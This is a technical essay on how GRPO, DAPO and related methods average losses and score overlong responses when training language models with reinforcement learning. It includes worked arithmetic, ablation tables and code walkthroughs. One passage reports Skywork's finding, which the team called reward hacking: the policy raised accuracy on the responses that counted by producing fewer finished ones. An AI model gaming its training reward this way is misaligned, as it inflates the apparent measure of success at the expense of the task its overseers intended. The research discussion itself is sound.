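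GRPO's averaging, despite its known bias, scored higher overall than both corrections, but its lead came from CountDown. On mathematics the three methods were practically tied, and GRPO's scored lowest with the 7B model. CountDown responses often ran past the length limit, and these very long responses dominated the gradient. Runs with DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's averaging had sudden spikes in entropy, often followed by drops in accuracy. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens for the 3B model did not change the order: GRPO's averaging scored 0.874, DAPO's 0.841 and Dr. GRPO's 0.819.

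The scores are also somewhat inflated for every method, because each is the best that a run reached on the test questions at any checkpoint. Still, the CountDown gap is large enough to suggest that equal token weights may make training less stable when responses often hit the length limit.

VL Norm, He and colleagues' own method, weights the summed gradient of response i by

(1/M) × (1/Lᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/Lⱼ)

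They call it unbiased because the weights in a group always add up to 1/M, so updates do not shrink as responses grow. But their argument treats the lengths as fixed, although each length depends on what the policy sampled. Within a group, the formula above gives the same relative weights as GRPO, so each token of the 10,000-token wrong response still gets a tenth of the punishment that each token of the 1,000-token one gets. Their main mathematics runs used a milder version, in which each token of the shorter response gets 5.6 times the punishment instead of 10 times.

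VL Norm's good scores therefore support the argument about noise, but they are not evidence that the method stops long wrong responses from being penalized too lightly. When He and colleagues added VL Norm to DAPO on CountDown, it reached in 375 steps the accuracy that DAPO alone took 1,000 steps to reach.

### Does the starting model matter?

*Tricks or Traps?* found that the better averaging method depended on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, the token-level loss learned faster, reached higher accuracy and was more robust, especially on hard questions. With Qwen3-8B, which had already been instruction-tuned, GRPO's averaging did better on most datasets. The paper attributes this to the tuned model's already stable reasoning, which makes equalizing the weight of its tokens unnecessary or even harmful.

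That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The tuned model also had less to gain. Training improved its accuracy by only about two percentage points, so differences between the two training curves could easily be noise. The result for the base model is more convincing, and it fits DAPO's result, which also came from a base model. In the paper that reports this experiment, a simple recipe for base models that combined the token-level loss with the batch-wide standard deviation did better than both GRPO and full DAPO.

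Other studies suggest that the choice of averaging method has little effect on final accuracy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (2025), Mu, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on either only wrong responses or only right ones. Training on wrong responses alone should make the bias easy to see, because GRPO's averaging should push the model steadily towards longer responses.

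The model trained only on wrong responses scored 34.95% on AIME 2024 with the bias and 33.18% with Liu, Chen and colleagues' correction. The model trained on right responses scored 34.01% and 33.65%, respectively. Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens at test time lowered the wrong-only model's score by 5.3 points with the bias and 4.9 without it. If the bias had made that model much wordier, the gap between those two drops should have been noticeably larger. However, training had the same 8,192-token limit, so responses could not have grown much longer.

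The largest study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that the loss-averaging method mainly affects how efficiently training uses compute, and hardly changes the accuracy a run eventually approaches. So a team has more reason to choose a method for its effect on length, cost and stability than to improve the final score.

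### When the bias makes responses shorter

GRPO's division by response length favours shorter right responses and longer wrong ones, so its overall effect on length depends on which push is stronger. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that this depends on accuracy. The average length should fall when most responses are right, because the push towards short right responses should then be stronger, and rise when most are wrong.

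In GRPO, though, the positive and negative advantages in a group always cancel out. If 12 of 16 responses are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so each side totals 6.9 in magnitude. Accuracy alone therefore has only a limited effect on the balance between them. For this reason, Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias fairly minor in GRPO. They found a much stronger effect in a related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO).

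GRPO clips each token separately, according to the ratio of its new probability to its old one. GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = (new probability of response i / old probability of response i)^(1/Lᵢ)

GSPO was designed to stabilize the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token. Its loss does not explicitly average over tokens, but the exponent 1/Lᵢ becomes a factor in the gradient, so the gradient is still divided by response length.

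Clipping then upsets the balance between right and wrong responses. A wrong response drops out of the update, along with all its tokens, once its ratio falls below the lower limit, and a right one does so once its ratio rises above the upper limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues used clip-higher, with limits of 0.998 and 1.0025. The lower limit is closer to 1, so wrong responses tend to drop out sooner. Right responses come to dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

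This happened with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. With all other settings the same, its responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO. The proposed correction, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length.

| Model | Test | GSPO score | LUSPO score | GSPO length | LUSPO length |
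|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | 37.3 | 41.3 | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 6,757 | 11,014 |

Lengths are average tokens per response on the validation questions. Removing the length bias made these responses longer, whereas in Dr. GRPO's experiment it kept responses shorter, so a team that corrects its loss can't assume average length will change in a particular direction. LUSPO's gains over GSPO are large, but its gains over GRPO are smaller. On the image benchmarks, GRPO averaged 44.0, GSPO 43.6 and LUSPO 45.6.

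The training questions also had a strong effect on response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GSPO on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about images, its responses collapsed in length. When they added DAPO's mathematics questions, each with a blank image attached, responses grew longer under the same loss. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning the mathematics questions require.

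### Checking the setting in the training code

*ARLArena* lists the options by the names that training programs use:

| Name | What the program divides by | Method |
|---|---|---|
| seq-mean-token-mean | each response's own length, then the number of responses | GRPO |
| token-mean | the total number of tokens | DAPO |
| seq-mean-token-sum-norm | the number of responses and a fixed maximum length | Dr. GRPO |

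The names are easy to mix up, and some published advice gets the effect backwards. Verma's handbook advises teams whose responses grow without gains in accuracy to suspect token-mean and switch to sequence-mean-then-token-mean, because it says token-mean spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly over many tokens. But GRPO's averaging, which the handbook recommends, is the method that does this. Token-mean applies the full penalty to each token of a long wrong response.

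The handbook is right that a long response as a whole has more influence on the update under token-mean. The update makes a wrong response less likely and a right one more likely, so a policy whose long responses succeed more often will produce longer responses. This lengthening comes from the reward and is what the team asked for. The handbook's other advice, to read the program's averaging code before trusting the formula, is also sound, as the five PPO implementations show.

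An agent's run through a task may enter training as several samples, for instance because the software split the text into tokens differently partway through. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that averaging by sample then weights the run by the number of samples it happens to be stored as. A run stored as three samples would get three times the weight of one stored as a single sample. The paper prefers a token average that treats the whole run as the unit.

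### Recognizing the bias in a run

If GRPO's division by response length is affecting training, wrong responses should get longer over time while right ones stay the same length or get shorter. Teams should therefore plot the lengths of right and wrong responses separately.

*R2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average lengths of right and wrong answers to the first 100 test questions of GSM8K. After 100 steps of GRPO, right answers averaged 212 tokens and wrong ones 281. Late in training, right answers still averaged 212, but wrong ones averaged 295. Wrong answers were already a third longer near the start, before the loss had much time to affect them, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias. The later growth of 14 tokens fits the prediction. But a GRPO-trained model of this kind gets about 80% of GSM8K right, so the average covers only about 20 wrong answers, and a few unusually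 long ones could account for the difference.

Wrong responses can be longer than right ones for ordinary reasons. Harder questions draw longer responses, as *Tricks or Traps?* also observed, and those responses are wrong more often. Even on a single question, a response that goes wrong may run longer because the model keeps trying to find the error.

A rise in the average length of wrong responses over time can also be misleading, because it may only reflect a change in which questions the model gets wrong. Suppose wrong responses average 500 tokens on easy questions and 3,000 on hard ones, and a test produces 100 of each, for an overall average of 1,750. If the model later makes only 20 mistakes on the easy questions but still 100 on the hard ones, the overall average rises to about 2,580, even though wrong responses to each kind of question are as long as before.

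To avoid this, a team can keep a fixed set of questions that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, sample each one many times at every checkpoint, and track the length of the wrong responses for each question. Truncated responses should be counted separately because they usually score as wrong and all have the maximum length, so a change in their number can shift the average by itself.

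If wrong responses to the same questions do grow longer, the averaging may be the cause, but a flaw in the reward could have the same effect. The direct test is to start two runs from the same checkpoint and change only the divisor in one of them, from each response's own length to a constant. Both runs should use the same advantage formula, because the original Dr. GRPO experiment also removed the standard deviation, which made the effect of the divisor hard to isolate. The learning rate may also need adjusting, because the constant changes the overall size of the updates. If wrong responses stop growing only in the run with the constant, the division by length was responsible.

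## Scoring responses that reach the length limit: DAPO's two rules

Generation stops at the length limit even if the policy is halfway through a sound derivation. The truncated response usually has no final answer, so the verifier gives it the same −1 as a finished response with a wrong answer. DAPO has two rules for such cases, overlong filtering and soft overlong punishment.

### Reward noise, not reward hacking

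The only reason *DAPO* gives for changing how truncated responses are scored is what it calls reward noise. A policy can lose reward for sound reasoning just because the reasoning is long, so the reward may be a misleading signal of whether the reasoning was valid. The paper reports that this noise can seriously disrupt training. It does not argue from reward hacking or present either overlong rule as a defence against guessing or padding.

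The errors always fall on the longest responses, so they push the policy in a consistent direction, which makes "noise" a slightly misleading word for them. Suppose a policy answers a hard question in two ways, each half of the time. A full derivation reaches the length limit 60% of the time and is right in 90% of the cases where it finishes. A rough estimate always finishes and is right half the time. The derivation is the sounder method, but it earns +1 only 36% of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is −0.28. The estimate's average is 0, so the update favours the estimate.

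Whether that is a mistake depends on the token limit the model will have after training. The estimate gives more right answers under the same limit, but the derivation would give many more under a higher one, in which case training has pushed the policy toward the worse method.

### Overlong filtering

Overlong filtering masks truncated responses by giving each of their tokens zero weight in the loss, so the update neither encourages nor discourages those responses. According to the paper, this made training much more stable and improved accuracy.

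The truncated responses still affect the rest of the group. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (kalomaze, 2026) points out that the program computes the advantages before masking, so a truncated response still counts towards the group's mean.

In the example with two methods, the mean reward is −0.14. A derivation that ends with the right answer is 1.14 above the mean, and one that ends with a wrong answer is 0.86 below it. Truncated derivations contribute nothing to the update. Before division by the standard deviation, the average contribution over all derivations is 0.36 × 1.14 − 0.04 × 0.86, or about +0.38. The figure for the estimate is +0.14, so the update now favours the derivation.

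But filtering does not train the policy to stay under the limit. A response that repeats the same sentence until it runs out of tokens goes unpenalized, just like a sound derivation that gets cut off.

### Soft overlong punishment

Soft overlong punishment does give the policy such a reason. It adds a length term to the ordinary reward of +1 or −1:

| Length of response y | R_length(y) |
|---|---|
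| \|y\| ≤ L_max − L_cache | 0 |
| L_max − L_cache < \|y\| ≤ L_max | ((L_max − L_cache) − \|y\|) / L_cache |
| \|y\| > L_max | −1 |

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, L_max is the length limit, and L_cache is the number of tokens over which the penalty grows. The DAPO team set L_max to 20,480 and L_cache to 4,096. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens, and each further token lowers the score by 1/4,096 of a point, or about 0.00024.

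| Length in tokens | Length term | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 19,456 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The paper's wording makes these settings easy to misread. It calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length" and introduces the formula by saying that the punishment begins once a response exceeds "the predefined maximum value". Both phrases refer to the length at which the penalty starts, but L_max in the formula is 20,480, where generation stops. A team that set L_max to 16,384 would start penalizing responses at 12,288 tokens.

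The last case in the formula never applies in DAPO's setup, because no response can be longer than 20,480 tokens. A truncated response has exactly that length and gets its −1 from the middle case. The last case applies only if a team sets L_max below the generation limit.

The penalty grows gradually as a response nears the limit, but the total score still drops abruptly at the limit. A correct response that finishes on the last allowed token scores 0. If it had needed one more token to state its answer, it would have scored −2. This two-point gap is as large as the gap between +1 and −1 without the penalty, so the score of a truncated response is as noisy as before. However, the gradual penalty can make truncation rarer by rewarding the policy for finishing sooner.

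The extra 4,096 tokens help more directly, by letting longer derivations finish. A derivation that needs 17,408 tokens scores 0.75 with them, but with a hard limit at 16,384 it would be cut off before reaching its answer and score −1.

Filtering cancels the punishment for a derivation that still doesn't finish, whereas soft overlong punishment doubles it from −1 to −2. In the example with two methods, if every derivation that finishes does so within 16,384 tokens, soft overlong punishment lowers the derivation's average reward from −0.28 to −0.88. The estimate's average reward stays at 0, so the update favours the estimate more strongly than it did with no rule.

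### The rule in code

The DAPO team built its system on verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. The configuration in verl's *Recipe* (2025) sets the maximum response length to 20,480, the overlong buffer to 4,096 and the penalty factor to 1. For a right response of 18,432 tokens, the main lines work as follows:

- `expected_len = self.max_resp_len - overlong_buffer_len` gives 20,480 − 4,096 = 16,384.
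- `exceed_len = valid_response_length - expected_len` gives 18,432 − 16,384 = 2,048.
- `overlong_reward = min(-exceed_len / overlong_buffer_len * overlong_penalty_factor, 0)` gives −2,048 / 4,096 × 1 = −0.5.
- `reward += overlong_reward` gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

For a response under 16,384 tokens, `exceed_len` is negative, so the fraction is positive and `min` replaces it with 0. The code has no line for the formula's last case and relies on the generation limit to keep the penalty from growing past 1.

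The descriptions around the code are less reliable than the code. According to verl's text, the penalty starts when a response exceeds the maximum response length, but the first line above subtracts the buffer from that maximum, so the penalty starts earlier. In NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to another training library, a comment labels the buffer of 4,096 as the threshold for penalties and the factor of 1.0 as the penalty per excess token. In DAPO's rule, 4,096 is the number of tokens over which the penalty increases, and 1.0 is the whole penalty at the limit. AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.dapo_reward module* describes the same settings more clearly, as a transition window in tokens and a magnitude.

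### A worked group

Take a group of four responses to one question:

- a right response of 2,000 tokens
- a right response of 18,432 tokens
- a wrong response of 500 tokens
- a truncated response of 20,480 tokens, which scores as wrong

With soft overlong punishment, the rewards are 1, 0.5, −1 and −2. Their mean is −0.375 and their standard deviation is about 1.19. The advantages under each combination of rules are:

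| Response | Neither rule | Filtering only | Soft punishment only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +1 | +1.15 | +1.15 |
| Right, 18,432 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Truncated, 20,480 tokens | −1 | left out | −1.36 | left out |

Soft punishment scores the longer right response below the shorter one, so training reinforces each token of the shorter one about 57% more strongly. It also discourages the truncated response more strongly. The short wrong response still scores −1, but its advantage shrinks from −1 to −0.52 because the truncated response lowers the group's mean score and widens the spread.

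With both rules, the truncated response's −2 shifts the mean before the response is dropped from the update. The short wrong response therefore still receives a reduced punishment, and the truncated response receives none.

### Effects on right answers and padding

Under soft overlong punishment, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because the lowest score for a right answer is 0 and the highest for a wrong one is −1. So a policy can't raise its score by giving a wrong answer in place of a right one it would have reached within the limit.

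A correct answer can still get a negative advantage, because the advantage depends on the group's mean reward. Suppose that of 16 responses, 14 are short and correct, one is short and wrong, and one is correct but takes 18,432 tokens. The mean reward is about 0.84, so the long response's reward of 0.5 is below average. Its advantage is −0.70, and the update discourages every token of a sound solution because of its length.

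With one wrong response in 16, the long right response's advantage becomes negative at about 16,930 tokens. If at least half the responses are wrong, its advantage stays positive at any length, provided that no other response in the group is long enough to be penalized. The penalty therefore discourages long right answers most on easy questions, where doing so also makes the most sense because the policy has already produced many shorter solutions.

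Soft overlong punishment doesn't penalize responses of up to 16,384 tokens for their length. A wrong response scores −1 whether it has 300 tokens or 16,000, and padding a right answer within that range doesn't lower its score either. The punishment therefore does nothing to stop a policy's wrong responses from growing from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens during training. DAPO's protection against that growth has to come from its token-level loss.

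### When a short wrong answer gains

In the worked group, the penalty only made the advantage of a short wrong answer less negative. On harder questions, it can make that advantage positive. Suppose that of 16 responses, one is right, one is a quick wrong guess, and 14 reach the length limit. Without the penalty, the right response gets an advantage of +3.87 and all the others get −0.26. With it, the rewards are 1 for the right response, −1 for the wrong guess, and −2 for each truncated response, with a mean of −1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The advantages become +3.67 for the right response, −0.33 for each truncated one, and +1.00 for the wrong guess.

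This happens to every wrong response of up to 16,384 tokens whenever the penalties in a group total more than twice the number of right responses. In the example, the penalties total 14 and there is only one right response. Dynamic sampling keeps the group because it contains both right and wrong responses.

The same effect changes an earlier comparison. On the invented question used to compare format rules, DAPO's ordinary reward favoured full attempts (right 10% of the time, wrong 30% and out of tokens 60%), which averaged −0.80, over blind guesses, which averaged −0.98. If the attempts that finish do so within 16,384 tokens, soft punishment lowers the average for full attempts to

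0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × (−1) + 0.60 × (−2) = −1.40

and the guess wins. These are the same averages as under the rule that scores −2 for a missing box, −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one. A truncated response is usually one with no box, so the length penalty works here like an unintended format reward.

How much this matters depends on how often responses hit the limit. DAPO's own run still improved. According to a verl guide (2025), a share of truncated responses above 0.1 often means that the limit is cutting off too much. An average below 0.1 can still hide a few hard questions on which most responses run out of tokens, so it is better to check the share for each question. Integer answers offer little protection, because the guess in the group of 16 gained even though it was wrong.

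### Groups where the penalty has no effect

Dynamic sampling removes groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so the penalty acts only in mixed groups. If the policy solves a question in all 16 samples and takes 20,000 tokens each time, it gets no training signal to be briefer. The penalty also doesn't discourage truncation on questions that the policy never solves, where truncation may be most common.

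Still, dropping these groups prevents division by the standard deviation from magnifying a tiny length penalty. If all four responses in a group are correct and one is 41 tokens past the length where the penalty starts, that response would otherwise get an advantage of −1.73.

This protection depends on the team's software. verl's configuration for DAPO filters by accuracy, as the paper does, but can also filter by other measures, including reward. NVIDIA's guide and the DAPO guide for ms-swift, another training library, both describe keeping every group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. If the program applies that test after adding the length penalty, a group of four right answers will pass when one of them is slightly long. Two teams can therefore both report using dynamic sampling and soft overlong punishment but train on different groups.

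Some teams want groups to contribute to training even when their results are all right or all wrong. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training a model to write database queries, adds DAPO's length penalty to six other reward terms. It uses the smaller terms partly to keep the advantages in such groups from becoming zero.

### Matching the penalty to the reward scale

DAPO subtracts a length penalty of up to 1 from a reward of +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. Many programs instead score right answers 1 and wrong ones 0. On that scale, the full penalty would reduce the score of a right answer at the length limit to 0, the same as a short wrong answer.

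Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, credit DAPO with popularizing the linear penalty and show how to convert it. Adding 1 to a reward of +1 or −1 and halving the result gives 1 or 0. Applying the same step to DAPO's full reward, where R is the reward for the answer, gives

(R + R_length + 1) / 2 = (R + 1) / 2 + R_length / 2

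so the penalty has to be halved as well. With the halved penalty, the worked group has rewards of 1, 0.75, 0 and −0.5, and its advantages are exactly the same as before. If the team forgets to halve it, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and the short wrong response's advantage shrinks from −0.52 to −0.17.

NVIDIA's example configuration avoids the problem by converting scores of 0 and 1 to −1 and +1. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, leaves this to the user. According to the *TRL documentation*, the library adds up all the reward functions, each with a weight of 1 unless the user chooses other weights, and its sample functions for checking answers use both scales. A team that scores answers 0 or 1 should therefore give the length penalty a weight of 0.5.

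TRL can also standardize each reward function's scores within the group and then add them, instead of standardizing the sum. The length penalty then counts as much as correctness in any group where it varies, however small it is. In the worked group, the combined scores would be +1.90, +0.70, −0.10 and −2.51 before a final scaling across the batch. The short wrong response, at −0.10, would go almost unpunished.

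Later work has also changed where the ramp starts and how steep it is. *ReSPO* (2026) keeps rewards of +1 and −1 and a maximum penalty of 1, but starts the ramp at 4,096 tokens and ends it at the limit of 8,192, so the ramp covers half of the allowed length, compared with a fifth in DAPO. *ReToolSQL* starts the ramp at 6,000 tokens and reaches a maximum penalty of 0.5 at 8,000, before weighting the penalty against the other reward terms.

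Any of these penalties makes the training reward harder to read as a measure of accuracy. With DAPO's scores, the mean reward is twice the accuracy, minus 1, minus the average length penalty. At 40% accuracy and an average penalty of 0.2, the mean reward is −0.4. It rises to −0.2 if accuracy improves to 50%, but also if accuracy stays at 40% and no responses are overlong. *ReSPO* labels its training curve, which can go below zero, "penalized training accuracy" for this reason. A team should log accuracy and the length penalty separately.

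### What the ablation can and cannot separate

The table below gives DAPO's full results on Qwen2.5-32B as the team added one change at a time. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at the whole exam.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
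| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

The two overlong rules account for 9 of the 20 points, which suggests that the treatment of long responses mattered a great deal in this setup. But the gain from each rule, as with the other changes, depends on which changes were already in place. The team added filtering first, when nothing else dealt with truncated responses. If the team had added soft punishment first, it might have gained more than three points from that rule and fewer from filtering.

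The smaller gains could also be chance. Each score is based on 960 answers to 30 questions, so a score near 40 has a standard error of up to 1.6 points from random sampling of the answers alone. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, and the table has only one score for each recipe.

The table's plus signs may not mean that each technique was added to all the earlier ones, either. According to verl's notes on the recipe, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it was "somehow overlapping" with the reward shaping. The training objective printed in the paper is consistent with this, as it has no term for masking truncated responses. So the team must have dropped filtering at some point between the second row and the last. If it did so when it introduced soft punishment, the three points measure the effect of replacing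 filtering with soft punishment, not of using both.

The verl team's own reproduction runs show how unstable the individual gains are:

| Recipe | DAPO paper | verl runs |
|---|---|---|
| Without token-level loss or dynamic sampling | 41 | 44 |
| Without dynamic sampling | 42 | 50 |
| Full DAPO | 50 | 52 |

Token-level loss added six points in verl's runs but one in the paper, while dynamic sampling added two points in verl's runs but eight in the paper. The run that scored 44 used different hardware and an older software image, which may explain part of the difference between its score and the others. The final scores are close, so the whole recipe seems reproducible even though the gain from each part is not. verl's recipe does not implement filtering, and its runs still matched or beat the paper's scores. This is fairly good evidence that a team using soft punishment can reach DAPO's result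 without filtering.

Other libraries have kept both rules. The *Paper Index* for Hugging Face's TRL library offers a configuration for reproducing the paper's setting, with filtering and soft punishment both switched on, and ms-swift recommends the same combination. TRL does not support dynamic sampling, so its version differs from the paper's best run in at least two ways. TRL's default settings include DAPO's token-level loss, under the name "dapo", but neither overlong rule, and they cut responses off at 256 tokens unless the user raises the limit. Researchers who report training with TRL's DAPO loss may therefore have scored truncated responses in the way the DAPO team set out to fix.

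## Deciding whether to mask, punish, keep or interrupt overlong responses

DAPO's results don't settle whether filtering is worth having alongside soft punishment, or whether either is better than leaving truncated responses alone. Later teams have tested this, and some have tried a different approach that gets an answer out of the model before it runs out of tokens. The four options are:

- Mask the response, which is DAPO's overlong filtering.
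- Punish it by degrees, which is DAPO's soft overlong punishment.
- Keep it as an ordinary failure, with the same score as a wrong answer.
- Interrupt it. At a set length, the program inserts a sentence telling the model to stop reasoning, and the verifier scores the answer that the model then gives.

### The pressure each option creates

In this example, a group of 16 responses to one question has four that finish with the right answer, four that finish with a wrong one and eight that run too long. Interrupting those eight would produce two right answers and six wrong ones, and the finished responses are short enough to avoid any penalty. The last column gives the average advantage of the finished responses minus that of the overlong ones, which shows how strongly the update favours finishing.

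| Option | Right, finished | Wrong, finished | Overlong | Push towards finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft punishment | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | 1.63 |
| Keep as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mask after computing advantages (DAPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 | left out | 0.58 |
| Interrupt | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 if right, −0.77 if wrong | 0.52 |
| Mask before computing advantages | +1.00 | −1.00 | left out | 0 |

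DAPO's masking still favours finishing, because truncated responses lower the group's mean reward before the mask removes them from the loss. Leaving them out of the mean as well eliminates this push towards finishing. Under interruption, the push depends on how often the forced answers are right, and it would be zero if they were right as often as the answers in responses that finished on their own.

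The options also differ in what they encourage when an attempt is going badly. If the team keeps truncated responses as failures, running out of tokens scores the same as a wrong answer, so the policy loses nothing by guessing before the limit. Under soft punishment, even a wrong guess scores better than running out, by 0.82 in this group. Under masking, a wrong answer gets −0.58 and a masked response gets nothing, so finishing is better only if the answer has more than a 25% chance of being right, which is the group's mean reward. Masking therefore discourages last-minute guesses, but it also removes the penalty for rambling past the limit.

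### The argument over masking

kalomaze's main objection to masking is that the policy has no need to avoid whatever the team masks, while the model's users have no mask to protect them from it.

kalomaze also objects that masked responses still count towards the group's mean, and regards this as a second bias.

DAPO argues for masking truncated responses because penalizing sound ones for their length makes the reward noisy. This matters most if many truncated responses are sound, as they may be early in training.

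*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests both sides of this argument. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Each batch had 256 questions and 16 responses per question. In a similar run by the same team, about 40% of responses hit this limit at first. The team compared three treatments:

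- With truncated responses kept as failures, truncation fell fastest and training accuracy rose.
- With truncated responses masked after the advantages were computed, as in DAPO, training accuracy also rose, but truncation fell less.
- With truncated responses left out of the advantage calculation too, accuracy among finished responses rose, but overall training accuracy fell and truncation climbed steadily.

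The team describes the last result as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy improved on the responses that counted but produced fewer of them.

These results support kalomaze's first objection and count against the second. Including truncated responses in the mean is inconsistent, as kalomaze says, but it gives the policy an incentive to finish, and excluding them made the results worse. The three treatments also rank as predicted in the table.

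All three treatments of truncated responses reached the same AIME 2024 accuracy at 32,000 tokens, which weakens the case for masking. Counting truncated responses as failures must have punished some sound reasoning, since the model's responses to AIME 2024 questions averaged about 12,500 tokens when it had 32,000 available. But in the team's main run, which used no mask, the first stage cut the average test response to about 5,400 tokens while accuracy stayed about the same. When the team later raised the limit, both length and accuracy rose, so the early pressure towards short responses had not done lasting damage.

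A second experiment supports this. One model trained with a 16,000-token limit throughout, and another with an 8,000-token limit for the first 540 steps and 16,000 after that. Both ended at about 60% on AIME 2024, but the second took roughly 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps.

Masking also shrinks the batch. If it removes 40% of the responses in a batch of 4,096, only about 2,460 contribute to the update. The team suggests this may be why the third treatment did not improve accuracy at 32,000 tokens.

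### The Open-R1 experience

kalomaze's cautionary example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. The project reported that overlong filtering was essential for stable training. It then ran into a recurring problem in which rewards rose during training while test scores fell. kalomaze suspects the mask, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so a mask on long responses removes much of the training on hard questions.

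The Open-R1 team tried a different remedy, raising the batch from 32 questions to 128, which seemed to stop the collapse. kalomaze, looking at the same plots, thinks one of the 128-question runs was also heading for collapse. A larger batch might help by making up for masked responses, but it would also reduce ordinary noise in the updates.

kalomaze admits that there are too many confounding factors to prove that the mask was at fault, and cites no matching run without it. Open-R1 is a reason to watch test scores when masking, but it is weak evidence that masking causes collapse.

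### Filtering at different length limits

Several teams have found that filtering helps most when the limit is low. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and the already tuned Qwen3-8B with limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 and much less at 20,000. Responses that ran over the 20,000 limit were more often repetitive or failed to end, while more of those that ran over the 8,000 limit were long but reasonable attempts.

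Filtering also affected length differently. With the 20,000-token limit, models trained with filtering wrote longer responses than those trained without it. With the 8,000-token limit, responses became shorter. This makes sense if the program computed the advantages before masking, as DAPO's does. The average advantage of a finished response is then

a × t / σ

where a is the accuracy of finished responses, t is the share of responses that hit the limit and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of 16, this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.433, or 0.58. When few responses hit the limit, t is small and the push towards finishing nearly disappears.

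*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a similar trend in a 7-billion-parameter model trained in stages with rising length limits. The model had already learned long reasoning from worked examples. Filtering gave a notable gain at 8,000 tokens and a smaller one at 16,000. It made little difference at 24,000, and at 32,000 the model did better without it.

This conflicts with the Skywork result at 8,000 tokens, where masking brought no gain on AIME 2024. Both teams started from 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, but their training data and other settings differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. A first-stage advantage may also matter little if later stages with higher token limits let the other model catch up.

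Filtering seems to be harmful at much higher limits. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. They report that filtering made responses grow rapidly, and they dropped it, but they give no figures for the comparison.

### When filtering fails at a low limit

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, used a limit of about 8,000 tokens and still got no benefit from filtering. Their 14-billion-parameter model, which solves mathematics problems using Python code, ran over the limit more often with filtering. They suggest that many of the overlong responses were repetitive, and that without a penalty the model had no signal to stop repeating itself.

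The model's starting point probably explains the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Shang and colleagues had taught it to follow instructions and call tools, but not to reason at length. Its responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, so a limit eight times that length left plenty of room for sound reasoning. The few responses that exceeded the limit were more likely to contain faulty reasoning.

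They therefore kept truncated responses and counted them as failures. During the first stage, the share of truncated responses rose above 10% several times but fell back each time. After 300 steps it had settled at around 10%, and both rewards and test scores had stopped improving. The team took this as a sign that the limit was now holding the model back, and raised it to 12,000 tokens. The average response grew from 4,000 tokens to 6,000, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 72.1% to 77.0%.

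Shang and colleagues give no scores for the run with filtering, and they present the run as practical experience, not as proof that filtering is ineffective. But their account shows that a policy can recover from spikes in truncation when truncated responses count as failures.

### Does filtering reduce repetition?

*rStar2-Agent* and *Tricks or Traps?* seem to disagree about repetition. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that as they trained the tuned model without filtering, a growing share of its overlong responses repeated endlessly. With filtering, this share fell and stayed low. They suggest that the model trained with filtering had become better at telling a finished response from an interrupted one.

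But their measure is the share of truncated responses that are repetitive, which can fall even when repetition does not. Suppose 10 of 100 responses hit the limit and six of them are repetitive, a share of 60%. If 20 of 100 later hit the limit and seven are repetitive, the share falls to 35%, even though there is one more repetitive response. At the 20,000-token limit, filtering made responses longer, so some of the fall could have come from more non-repetitive responses reaching the limit. Measuring repetitive responses as a share of all responses would avoid this problem.

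### Tests of the gradual penalty

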